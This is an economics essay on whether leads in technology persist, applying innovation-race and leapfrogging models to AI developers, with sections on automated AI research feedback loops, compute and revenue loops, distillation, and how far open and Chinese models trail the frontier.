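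Their model is a version of the step-by-step race between two firms. Akcigit and Ates (2020), in *Slowing Business Dynamism and Productivity Growth in the United States*, set out a simple case in which the lead can be at most one step. A follower can draw level through its own research, which succeeds at a rate of x_F, or through copying, which succeeds at a rate of δ. If each level firm innovates at a rate of x_0, the share of industries with a single leader is

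μ = 2x_0/(2x_0 + x_F + δ)

A lower δ increases this share because leaders keep their position for longer and level firms try harder to get ahead, since leading is now worth more. Followers also try harder, but their effort increases less.

The size of these effects is easy to work out for the earlier example of a one-step race when level firms earn nothing. Suppose each step raises productivity by 10%.

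| Chance of copying per year (δ) | Success rate of each level firm | Success rate of a follower's research | Average length of a lead | Industries with a single leader | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% a year | 6% a year | 3.8 years | 67% | 1.67% a year |
| 10% | 32% a year | 10% a year | 5.0 years | 76% | 1.45% a year |
| 5% | 36% a year | 12% a year | 5.8 years | 81% | 1.33% a year |
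| 0 | 40% a year | 15% a year | 6.6 years | 84% | 1.22% a year |

If δ suddenly falls from 20% to 10%, growth first rises from 1.67% to 2.05%, because firms that are level with their rivals immediately work harder, and a third of industries are still level. Growth then falls to 1.45% as more industries acquire a leader. Akcigit and Ates suggest this pattern may help explain why American productivity grew quickly from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s and slowly afterwards. In their simple model, a fall in δ can raise or lower long-run growth, depending on how strongly firms respond.

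Economists have proposed many other explanations. Slower growth of the labour force may have reduced the number of new firms, and good ideas may have become harder to find. Some economists blame occupational licensing or weaker antitrust enforcement. Others point to technologies that favour large firms, such as those that depend on private data, though these may help leaders partly by making them harder to copy.

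Akcigit and Ates compared explanations by calibrating a richer model, which also allows new firms to enter, and changing one factor at a time. In *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory* (2019), they report that they considered changes in entry costs, corporate taxes and tax incentives for research as alternatives to slower diffusion. Only slower diffusion could account for both the direction and size of all the trends. In the published paper, they assign it the dominant role.

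That conclusion depends on the model, because nobody observes δ directly. Akcigit and Ates describe it as a stand-in for anything that helps followers learn from leaders. Stricter patent enforcement and private customer data would both lower it, though they call for different policies. A decline in δ beat the other explanations in the model, but that doesn't rule out causes the model omits. Some of the trends are also disputed. Several economists think the rise in markups partly reflects how others measured costs, and a study of the Netherlands found no widening gap between the best firms and the rest.

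Akcigit and Ates have some more direct evidence. The firms that already hold the most patents have gained a larger share of them, and industries where this happened tend to show other signs of declining dynamism. Inventors who move to large established firms earn much more than those who join young firms, but produce fewer and less important innovations. Both findings fit the idea that leaders use patents and staff partly to keep rivals from catching up, although large firms could also be hiring inventors for projects that don't lead to patents.

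### How a follower can overtake

Copying alone can bring a follower level with the leader but not past it, because a follower that has caught up has nothing left to copy. To overtake, the follower must grow faster by its own efforts or adopt something the leader does not want.

Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, explain why a leading country might turn down a better technology. Most technical change favours the leader, but occasionally a major new technology appears for which experience with the old one helps little. The leader is so good at using the old technology that the new one is initially no improvement. A country with less experience and lower wages can use the new technology to break into the market.

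Suppose workers in the leading country earn $20 an hour and make 10 units an hour with the old technology, while workers in the follower country earn $12 and make 5. A new technology lets inexperienced workers in either country make 8 units an hour, rising to 20 with practice.

| Labour cost per unit | Leading country | Following country |
|---|---|---|
| Old technology | $2.00 | $2.40 |
| New technology, at first | $2.50 | $1.50 |
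| New technology, with practice | $1.00 | $0.60 |

Producers in the leading country keep the old technology because switching would raise their costs from $2.00 to $2.50. Producers in the following country switch and undercut them. With practice, the following country's workers become twice as productive as the leading country's workers are with the old technology, and the following country takes the lead.

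This requires a new technology that starts out worse than the old one is for experienced workers but eventually becomes better. The wage gap must also be large enough, since the following country could not have undercut the leader if its wages had been above $16. Finally, experience with the old technology must help little with the new one. If it had let the leading country's workers start at 15 units an hour, their cost would have been $1.33 a unit, and the leading country would have switched at once and kept the market.

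Foresight could also prevent the reversal. A firm in the leading country that expected costs to fall to $1.00 might temporarily accept a loss of 50 cents a unit. But if its workers' new skills would soon spread to other local firms, it would bear the whole loss for only part of the benefit, and might reasonably leave the experiment to others.

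## Feedback from AI systems to AI development

An AI developer's product can help build its successor, unlike an airliner or a memory chip. If better models do more of the research that leads to better models, the feedback exponent p may exceed 1, depending on how quickly useful ideas get harder to find. Whether a lead then grows also depends on who can use the better models.

### The research loop

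The loop starts when researchers improve the software, for example with a better training method. The developer can then use the same chips to train a more capable model or run more copies of the one it has. The models write code and run experiments, which leads to further improvements. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements early, so later ones take more work.

Let A be software efficiency, so that doubling A halves the computing power, or compute, that a developer needs to reach a given capability. A model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 describes progress as

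dA/dt = R^λ·A^(1−β)

where R is research effort. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find as software improves. With constant research effort, the feedback exponent is 1 − β, so a lead in software decays.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. This gives

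dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

and p is 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 if λ exceeds β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β exceeds 1. The quantity r is the return to software research. In the long run, each doubling of research effort brings r doublings of efficiency. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the same dividing line, with potentially superexponential growth above it and a gradual slowdown below it.

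Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, of the research organisation Forethought, argued in 2025 that this return largely determines whether automated research would set off a "software intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration without additional chips. A related Forethought model by Davidson and Thomas Houlden uses a central value of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows what these values imply if λ is 0.6 and efficiency initially takes a year to double. The last column assumes the follower has the same kind of loop and learns nothing from the leader.

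| Return to research r | Feedback exponent p | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Small percentage lead after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 22 months | 274 years | Shrinks to 1/500 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 11 months | 6 months | Doubles |
| 3.6 | 1.43 | 9 months | 24 days | Grows about 20-fold |

The range therefore includes almost every possible answer. Even at the central value, efficiency has to grow a thousandfold before a small lead doubles.

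*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) explains why the estimates are so uncertain. Ho and Whitfill first used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. Their central estimates of r exceeded 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the full set of estimates included values below 1. They then used figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. If compute makes up two thirds of research spending, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, and r is 0.96.

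Neither method counts all the effort that went into the results. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe much to work in computer vision, and OpenAI draws on academic research. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise the estimate of r.

### Whether scarce compute blocks the loop

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software doesn't make more chips. In the simplest correction by Ho and Whitfill, doubling the number of researchers without adding compute for experiments raises research effort by only 26%, because labour has a weight of one third. The correction cuts r to a third, so Forethought's central estimate drops from 1.2 to 0.4, and p drops from 1.1 to 0.7. Progress would still accelerate only if r were above 3 before the correction.

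That weight reflects how developers divide their spending today. If plentiful AI labour can replace some experiments, perhaps by choosing them better or learning more from small ones, the loop will be stronger than the correction implies. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, compute limits the speed of research however high r is.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace compute by looking at how AI companies responded when the relative price of the two changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues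 propose a cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

Compute may also limit how much a developer gains from an improvement. Hans Gundlach and co-authors reported in 2025 that algorithms had improved faster for very large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of software efficiency and compute. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and an efficiency of 100, while the follower has 50 of each. Their capabilities are 10,000 and 2,500. Copying the leader's software would not help the follower, which lacks the compute to benefit from it. The leader's advantage in chips would then keep it ahead even if every idea leaked. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because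 their compute was growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that AI does all the research. They describe each link in the loop by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities, and progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if

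(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. A 2.7-fold increase in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index, so the loop is strong enough if each additional point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

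Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which is 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of about twelvefold. They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

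The 9% is probably too high as an average. It relies on self-reports and treats a gain in engineers' work as a gain in all research effort. If labour has a weight of one third, fourfold productivity raises research effort by a factor of 1.6, or 3% per point. But an average hides recent changes. If the entire fourfold gain came with the last eight points, productivity rose 19% per point over that stretch, which is above the threshold. Adjusted for labour's share, the figure is 6%.

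In the growth law, p = 1 − β·(1 − s), where s is the strength of the loop. If λ and β are both 0.6, the 9% figure gives s = 0.56 and p = 0.74, and the 3% figure gives p of about 0.5. With either value, a lead in software decays even if the follower copies nothing.

### Evidence from inside and outside the companies

Most of the evidence for a strong loop comes from AI companies. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. It also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with human researchers' decisions. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows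 that OpenAI expects the models to be useful, but it doesn't show how much they speed up its research.

Self-reports can be badly wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is better evidence about self-reports than about current models. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported.

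Tests of what models can do without human help give mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. METR also had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made almost no progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human work kept producing gains for longer, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, so another attempt might have stalled earlier or later.

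### Spurts that stall

If AI speeds up only part of the work, one would expect early success followed by a plateau. Suppose training a model involves two jobs, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that job reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and another tenfold improvement reduces it to 50.5. However much AI improves that job, overall efficiency cannot double unless somebody also improves the other one.

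A component can also be close to its natural limit. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a time and then slows. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

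A spurt can widen a lead and later close it. In the example, a leader that starts first soon has nearly twice the follower's efficiency. It then stops improving at the limit, and the follower catches up once it makes the same improvements. The leader keeps its advantage only if it uses the spurt to solve the harder problem first.

AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much more useful in the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate these narrow and broad capabilities because only the narrow ones feed back into AI development. A developer might then widen its lead over a rival on research benchmarks while its customers noticed little difference between the two companies' models.

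### Private and common loops

A feedback loop can be private, running on a developer's own unreleased models, or common, running on models that its rivals can also buy. If an internal model triples the leader's research speed while the best model on sale doubles the follower's, the leader does nine months' worth of research in three months and the follower does six. If the leader then sells the model, their research speeds become equal again. The leader keeps the three months' worth of research it gained, unless the follower copies the results, but its advantage stops growing.

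*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a matrix to describe how AI developers' progress feeds into their own and each other's research. Each row represents a developer, and each column represents a source of progress that developer benefits from. Diagonal entries measure how strongly a developer's progress feeds its own later research, and the other entries measure transfer between developers. All entries are relative to the rate at which further progress gets harder, so a lone developer's progress accelerates if its diagonal entry exceeds 1.

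Suppose that two developers each have a private loop of strength h. Both also use the leader's released models, which adds a common loop of strength c. The matrix is

| Effect on | From the leader's progress | From the follower's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | h + c | 0 |
| Follower | c | h |

The largest eigenvalue of the matrix is h + c, and by Burtsev's criterion the field as a whole accelerates if this exceeds 1. But for the lead, one has to subtract the follower's row from the leader's. The common loop raises both developers' progress by the same amount and cancels out. If m is a small percentage lead, v the growth rate of capability and β again the rate at which ideas get harder to find, then

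dm/dt = v·β·(h − 1)·m

The lead compounds only if the strength of the private loop alone exceeds 1. In every row of the table, h + c is 1.2, so the field accelerates equally. Capability grows at a rate of 1 per year (2.7-fold annually), and β is 0.5.

| Private loop h | Common loop c | What happens to a small percentage lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | Halves every 1.4 years |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Halves every 3.5 years |
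| 1.0 | 0.2 | Stays the same |
| 1.2 | 0 | Doubles every 6.9 years |

In the first row, the lead shrinks as fast as it would if AI did no research at all. Estimates of r alone are therefore of little use for predicting leads, because they measure how an entire field turns effort into progress, including through ideas that move between developers. The lead depends on the part of that progress that each developer keeps to itself.

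Burtsev simulated three closed laboratories that have strong internal feedback loops but exchange little, and they gradually diverge. In another simulation, no developer's own loop is strong enough to accelerate its progress, but open exchange between developers accelerates the whole field. This open field moves from the lower to the higher of two capability thresholds in 2.8 years, while the first of the closed laboratories takes 6.1. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanisms, so they are not evidence about real companies.

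The time needed to build a new model also limits how quickly a private loop can widen a lead, because an improvement helps later research only once the developer has built it into a working model. Burtsev considers a delay of half a year plausible. With that delay and a private loop of 1.2, a small lead takes at least 1.9 years to double, however fast the research goes. With a private loop of 2, it can double every six months.

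### Whether automation makes every gap grow

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes, but does not endorse, a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters believe that once AI systems do most AI research, any gap between the leader and others "could only grow over time". The paper also cites a prediction in an Anthropic pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

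The argument is partly right. Suppose that the leader is three months ahead and both developers' capability triples each year, so the leader's capability is 1.32 times the follower's. When the leader reaches the level at which AI can do the research, its growth rate rises tenfold. Three months later, just before the follower reaches that level, the leader's capability is 15.6 times the follower's, even though the leader is still only three months ahead.

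But the follower then speeds up in the same way. If both continue to grow at the new rate, the ratio stays at 15.6. If ideas become harder to find and growth slows to its original pace, the ratio falls back to 1.32. When both developers grow exponentially at the same constant rate, only the absolute gap widens, so the "exponentially compounding progress" in Amadori and colleagues' summary of the doctrine would not by itself raise the ratio. For the ratio to keep rising, growth has to keep accelerating.

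Full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee that a lead will compound. With an r of 0.4, leads would decay even if AI did all the research. If r is above 1 but the leader sells its best models, rivals get most of the acceleration too. And if rivals can copy results, the leader's private feedback loop must also add to its lead faster than copying reduces it.

Even a strong private loop may weaken. In one version of Burtsev's model, each approach to AI has a limit, and progress gets harder as developers near it. Halfway to the limit, progress is twice as hard as at the start, so a private loop that began at 1.5 falls to 0.75 if its other parts haven't changed. That loop's lead stops compounding one third of the way to the limit. A new approach can restart the loop, but a developer other than the current leader may find it.

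Automated research could therefore widen the gap, and seems likely to for a while if the leader automates first and keeps its best models to itself. But the gap would keep growing indefinitely only if the private loop stayed above 1, and no current estimate comes close to showing that it would.

### Revenue that buys compute

A developer with a better model can also win more customers, spend the revenue on compute and train an even better model. This loop is slower because the company has to earn the money and install the chips first. However, rivals cannot use the leader's revenue to train their own models.

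The feedback exponent for compute, p, can be calculated from the same index. If compute affects capability in the same way as software efficiency, a 2.7-fold increase adds 6.5 points. If compute purchases are also proportional to revenue, and each point raises revenue by 5%, p is about 0.3 and a lead in compute decays. If each point raises revenue by 20%, p is about 1.2 and the lead compounds. The threshold between decay and compounding is again about 15% per point.

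A rough calculation suggests that the typical company is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic as an exception. The 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 took at most 19 months. At threefold annual growth, revenue would rise 5.7-fold in that time, or 11% per point, which gives a p of about 0.7. A company's revenue would have needed to grow roughly 4.7-fold a year to pass the threshold.

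This calculation attributes all the growth in revenue to better models, although some of it came from customers who were just discovering what existing models could do. It also follows companies over time, while a lead depends on how buyers respond to a difference between two models sold at the same time. That response could be much stronger, because a customer who leaves one developer usually goes to another.

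Current revenue also matters less than the loop implies. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment. A follower can therefore buy as much compute as the leader if its investors expect it to catch up, until they lose patience. The loop then depends on investors' expectations, and a leading model may attract more capital before it earns anything.

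The revenue loop also conflicts with the private research loop. A developer gives up sales if it keeps its best model to itself, but selling the model lets rivals use it for their own research. Restricting what customers can do with the model, or selling a weaker version, might preserve part of both advantages.

### Customer data and switching

Customers also provide data by correcting a model's answers, accepting or rejecting its code, and revealing which tasks it fails at. In *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish between learning across users, where one customer's data improves the product for everyone, and learning within a user, where a customer's own use improves the product for that customer. How far either kind of learning protects a leader depends partly on the shape of the learning curve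 and on how much data the firms already have.

Suppose that a model's error rate equals one divided by the square root of its number of customers. A leader with 200 customers has an error rate of 7.1%, while a follower with 100 has one of 10%, a difference buyers may well notice. With two million customers against one million, the rates are 0.07% and 0.1%. The leader still makes 29% fewer errors, but few buyers would choose a model for that reason. Learning across users therefore protects a leader best while more data still improves the model enough for customers to care, as it may for rare or difficult tasks.

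Rivals can also get data elsewhere. Specialist companies such as Surge AI and Scale AI sell training data, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help design the practice tasks that later models train on. A developer with few customers could then buy or generate much of the data it lacks, which would make data another common input.

Learning within a user works more like a switching cost. A programmer who uses a model through a standard interface may be able to change suppliers by editing a few lines of code. A company that has tested its procedures on one model, connected it to internal documents and built up a long record of past work has more to redo. Customers who let a model remember their preferences may also have to teach a new one from scratch, unless they can transfer them.

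Easy switching between models can help a leader extend its lead, but it also makes the lead easier to lose. If customers switch readily to the best model, one extra point on the index may well bring 20% more revenue, and the leader's compute advantage compounds. But a challenger that gets one point ahead then gains the same 20%, and the revenue loop starts to favour the challenger. If customers rarely switch, the same point may bring only 5%. The loop is then too weak to widen a lead, but the leader keeps most of its income after a rival releases a better model, and has time to respond.

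## How fast AI capabilities spread to followers

A private research loop widens a leader's advantage only if it outpaces copying by rivals. The speed of that copying is the diffusion rate δ. In AI, researchers have mostly measured how many months followers trail the leader, rather than δ itself. That lag also depends on how much research the followers do themselves.

### How followers learn from leaders

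Followers can read a leader's papers, or work out its methods from whatever it reveals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several rivals had reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less compute. Secrecy slows this learning, but rivals can still see that a method works, which may be what persuades them to put effort into it. Even a follower that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Leaders also read their followers' papers, so learning from rivals doesn't always narrow the gap.

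Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run and modify the model. Other developers can then start from a strong model instead of from scratch. *Two Loops* (2026), a report from USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face. It argues that this openness lets Chinese laboratories innovate close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute. The best models have generally been closed, with their weights kept private, so open weights mostly help followers learn from one another. They would learn less this way if developers stopped publishing weights, and Epoch AI saw signs in early 2026 that Alibaba was moving toward doing so.

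A follower can also learn from a closed model by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers, which is usually called distillation. Some skills transfer much better than others. DeepSeek's R1 model, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, solved 97.3% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on its answers solved 92.8%. On difficult science questions, the scores were 71.5% and 49.1%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in compute several times smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

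Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models, a practice known as distillation. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (word fragments) this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. In September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, made a similar accusation against Chinese developers, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. It also reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and that developers make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning. Keeping the best model off the market would prevent its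 distillation completely, but the developer would lose the sales.

Know-how spreads when people change employers, but *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, which describes American companies recruiting one another's key staff, concludes that it spreads this way only slowly and at high cost. Pay limits the flow of researchers to China. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. But fewer may be going now. The Next Web (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

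Someone who stole the weights of an unreleased model would immediately have the leader's current capability, but not necessarily the knowledge needed to train the next model. In the equations, theft is therefore a single jump in the thief's capability rather than a higher δ. Better security makes theft less likely. Outsiders can't tell how much theft affects the lags that researchers measure, because victims may not notice it or may not disclose it.

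Chips determine how much a follower can do with what it learns, though they carry no knowledge themselves. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. American export controls limit what chips Chinese companies can buy, though some can smuggle them or rent them in data centres abroad. In the two-competitor model of copying, more chips mainly raise the follower's own growth rate, g_F, rather than δ.

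### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind the best models on its Capabilities Index for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

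Epoch AI resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the samples. This test is lenient, because a model that is probably still worse can pass. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the older model's, the average lag is six months.

The score gap supports the longer figure. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points are about seven months of progress. The earlier gap of around 7 points is at the low end of the newer estimate's 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, so the move from three months to four is weak evidence that followers are falling further behind.

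*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the cyberattack skills of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months before. AISI also had models attack simulated networks on their own. In one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. This lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months AISI had found for open models from January to September 2025. AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

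The measured lag depends considerably on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind on a broad index from the company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results with longer lags. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, the next version, trailed closed models by six to seven months on cyber skills, and in September, open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

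### American and Chinese developers

Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the gap between countries overlaps with the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind on nine benchmarks, two of which the developer could not have trained on.

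In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to have nearly caught up with the leading American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of website coding, and it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth as American companies released new models. Measuring a follower's lag on a single date can mislead, because the lag shrinks suddenly when the follower releases a model and then grows by a day every day until it releases another.

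Kimi K3 was still a real advance. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can handle many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. The best estimate of the American lead in 2026 is probably six to nine months on broad tests, and less on some kinds of everyday coding.

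A percentage difference between test scores depends on where the scale starts, so a small percentage can still represent a gap of months. On Epoch AI's index, 8 points are only 5% of the leading score but represent about seven months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a difference of 2.7% between the two countries' top models, but that percentage alone doesn't show how many months separate them.

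Companies with far less compute have stayed months behind for years, but American companies with comparable compute overtake each other within weeks. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Google took first place from OpenAI in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro and lost it 23 days later to GPT-5.2. Google regained first place in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost it again after two weeks. The margins were often smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so some of these changes may not be real.

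### What a lag in months leaves out

Developers can train their models to do well on public benchmarks, and followers may do this more than leaders. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can degrade the models' performance.

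Published scores also leave out models that nobody outside the company can use. If a leader holds a model for three months before releasing it, its real lead over a rival that releases at once is three months longer than it looks.

The lag in capabilities also doesn't measure how many copies of a model each developer can run. Suppose a follower's model matches the leader's from seven months ago, but the leader has ten times as many chips. The leader can then run about ten times as many copies for research, if each copy needs the same computing power. This advantage would remain even if the follower's model caught up.

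Finally, the same lag can mean different ratios of software efficiency, depending on how fast progress is. In the previous section's conversion, 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index correspond to a 2.7-fold difference in software efficiency. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag is 4.7 points, or a ratio of about 2. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the same lag would be 9.3 points, or a ratio of 4.2. The index has risen roughly in a straight line since September 2024, so a constant lag has meant a constant ratio.

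scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. All of the measurements above look backwards. They are calendar lags, and they predict the catch-up time only if conditions stay the same.

### Doing the same with less compute

A follower with few chips benefits because the compute needed to reach any given capability falls over time. Ho and Whitfill estimate that training efficiency roughly triples each year, which implies that a model needs only a third as much compute a year later. As a rough check, Epoch AI's data show that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train in March 2023, and that 21 months later DeepSeek-V3 beat its score with 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

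These numbers are enough to explain a lag of about the observed size. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, both expand their compute 3.7-fold a year (the rate at which OpenAI's spending on it grew), and both have the same algorithms at any given time. Each company's compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency then grows about 11-fold a year, and the follower reaches the leader's present level in 11.5 months. If distillation reduces the compute the follower needs by another factor of three, the follower reaches that level in six months.

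In this example, algorithms spread instantly, but the follower still trails by half a year because it has fewer chips. A developer with more chips and slower access to the leader's ideas could have the same lag, so δ can't be inferred from the measured lags alone. In the earlier model of copying, the ratio settles at 1 + (g_L − g_F)/δ, so a steady lead shows only how large the difference between the two developers' own growth rates is relative to δ.

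### How long a leader could stop

Stopping the leader would separate the two, because the follower's copying would fade while its own research continued. The economist Li Gan has modelled this case. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a follower's progress as

dF_B/dt = own research + δ·(F − F_B)

where F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. The follower's own research speeds up as it acquires chips and as its models improve.

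The simplest version holds the follower's own research at a constant speed a. Let G₀ be the gap when the leader stops. The follower at first gains a + δG₀ per month, but as the gap shrinks there is less left to copy. It draws level after

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, with u = δG₀/a

The quantity u compares copying with own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, the leader's initial lead in months is L = G₀/(a + δG₀), and dividing T* by L gives

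T*/L = (1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u

Without copying, u is zero and the ratio is 1, so the catch-up time equals the lead. The more the follower relied on copying, the longer it needs to catch up.

Gan's main case has a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time. This ratio of 2 requires u to be about 3.9, which means copying supplied 80% of the follower's progress. The table tracks this follower month by month.

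| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap, in months of the leader's earlier progress | Follower's speed, relative to the leader's earlier speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

Over two thirds of the gap closes in the first six months and the rest in the next six, by which time the follower depends almost entirely on its own research. In Gan's full model, where research accelerates, δ is 10.6% a month and copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

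A follower six months behind the leader, but with the same compute, would need only 4.4 months to reach the leader's current position, even if it copied nothing. It would be faster because it could use today's chips, while the leader had to use older ones. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity therefore doubles every year. Compute would also keep growing during an agreed pause, so a follower that broke the agreement after one year would catch up in 8.6 months instead of twelve. If it broke the agreement after two years, it would need 5.7 months.

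None of this measures the real δ. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, and labels both as judgements. The group proposed a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly twelve. The proposed lag is reasonable given the measured lags, but no leader has ever stopped long enough to test the catch-up time. The result of the simple formula depends heavily on these judgements, even with the catch-up time fixed at twelve months.

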